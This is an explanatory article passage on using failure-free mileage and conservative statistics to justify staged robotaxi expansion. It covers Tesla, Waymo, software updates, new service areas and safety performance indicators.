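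Very bad software would probably have failed already, and slightly faulty software will probably get through the next stage without failing too. The worst case is between these two, so the engineers use the value of x that gives the lowest result.

| Length of the next stage | Worst-case chance of a failure |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the driving so far | 0.4% |
| Equal to the driving so far | 2.6% |
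| Ten times the driving so far | 7.3% |
| Any length, with no driving so far | 10% |

A failure-free record therefore supports an expansion proportional to its length. If all of Tesla's 10 million robotaxi miles were unsupervised, its unsupervised mileage grew about 26-fold between July and December. Under these assumptions, the July record would have reduced the worst-case chance of a failure during that growth from 10% to only 8.6%. Reviewing the record at intermediate points would let Tesla stop the expansion if a failure appeared.

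Staging limits the harm that faulty software can do before the company reacts, but it doesn't make the software safer. Suppose a fault causes one serious failure per million miles, and the company takes a week to recognise the first failure and stop its cars. A small fleet that drives 7,000 miles a day would average 0.05 further failures in that week. A fleet that drives as much as Waymo's, about 550,000 miles a day, would average almost four.

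### After an update

These calculations assume that the software stays the same. Zhao and colleagues name updates as one reason why a constant failure rate may not hold, although they accept that it can still be a useful approximation. How useful it is depends on the update. Some updates introduce dangerous faults, as did the release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. If each release has a 1% chance of introducing such a fault, the chance that 20 releases introduce none is 82%. Engineers who began with 90% confidence would be left with 74%, unless new tests or driving restored some of it.

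Software reliability growth models instead treat updates as improvements. They fit a curve to the falling failure rate as engineers fix bugs, then extend it to predict future failure rates. According to Zhao and colleagues, nobody can trust such a model in advance, and even one that usually predicts a system well can sometimes be seriously wrong. They cite earlier work that applied these models to Waymo's disengagement data up to 2019 and found that the result depended on the choice of model.

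Software updates particularly weaken Tesla's total of supervised miles as evidence. The company's chart separates miles on version 12 and later from those on version 11 and earlier. Tesla has also condensed version 14 into a "lite" version for cars with an older computer. Lambert quotes a shareholder who wrote in a question that Tesla has acknowledged these cars can't support unsupervised driving. If customers' cars begin to drive unsupervised with version 15, almost none of the billions of miles recorded by 2026 will have been driven with that version.

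When the software changes, engineers can recover part of the old evidence about perception by replaying recordings through the new version. To test the new version's driving decisions, they need another period of supervision or a limited release, which must last longer for a large change to the planner than for a corrected map.

### After a change of ODD

Expanding to new places weakens the safety evidence from earlier driving, even if the software doesn't change. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco that, during early testing, drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet spent more time in dense districts, and the human crash rate for its mix of driving was more than 30% above the county average. Projecting the early record onto the later service would have underestimated the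 number of crashes.

Suppose a company has 10 million clean miles in its old service area and 100,000 in a new one, which will account for 20% of its driving. It can calculate a limit for each area and weight them by their shares:

0.8 × 3/10,000,000 + 0.2 × 3/100,000 ≈ 1/160,000.

Pooling all 10.1 million miles would have given a limit of one failure per 3.4 million miles, about 21 times as strict. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the new area. The company can count its old miles toward the new area only to the extent that it can show the new streets pose the same problems. A neighbouring suburb with the same road layout might qualify, but a freeway, with higher speeds and coned-off lanes, would not.

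The best argument for a large customer fleet is that it has already driven in most of the places where a company might launch. Tesla can therefore look for perception failures in those places before sending any robotaxis, while Waymo has to send test cars first. Elluswamy expects the time needed to launch in a new city to approach zero, and expects Tesla eventually to operate in whole states. But Tesla still can't tell from its customers' recordings how often the software would crash in those places without a driver.

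### Releasing on more than mileage

At release, a company will have too few miles to be confident about rare crashes. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, by Koopman and Michael Wagner, therefore proposes basing the release decision on a feasible amount of testing together with engineering rigour, a strong safety culture and a commitment to learn from failures in the field. A long clean record would not be enough if the company could not explain why its system should be safe.

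In conservative Bayesian inference, evidence of this kind justifies the initial confidence, θ. But engineering rigour and safety culture are hard to quantify, and a company has an interest in rating its own highly. If it sets θ at 95%, it meets the 95% target without any driving. Someone outside the company should therefore examine how it arrived at θ.

Koopman and Wagner also want companies to monitor safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the assumptions behind a release still hold. For example, a safety argument may depend on the tracker losing a nearby pedestrian for more than half a second in at most one encounter in 100,000. If fleet data show a rate of one in 10,000, the company has a reason to return to an earlier stage before anyone is hurt. If an indicator had allowed no entries into closed freeway lanes, each of Waymo's would have breached it, even without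 a collision.
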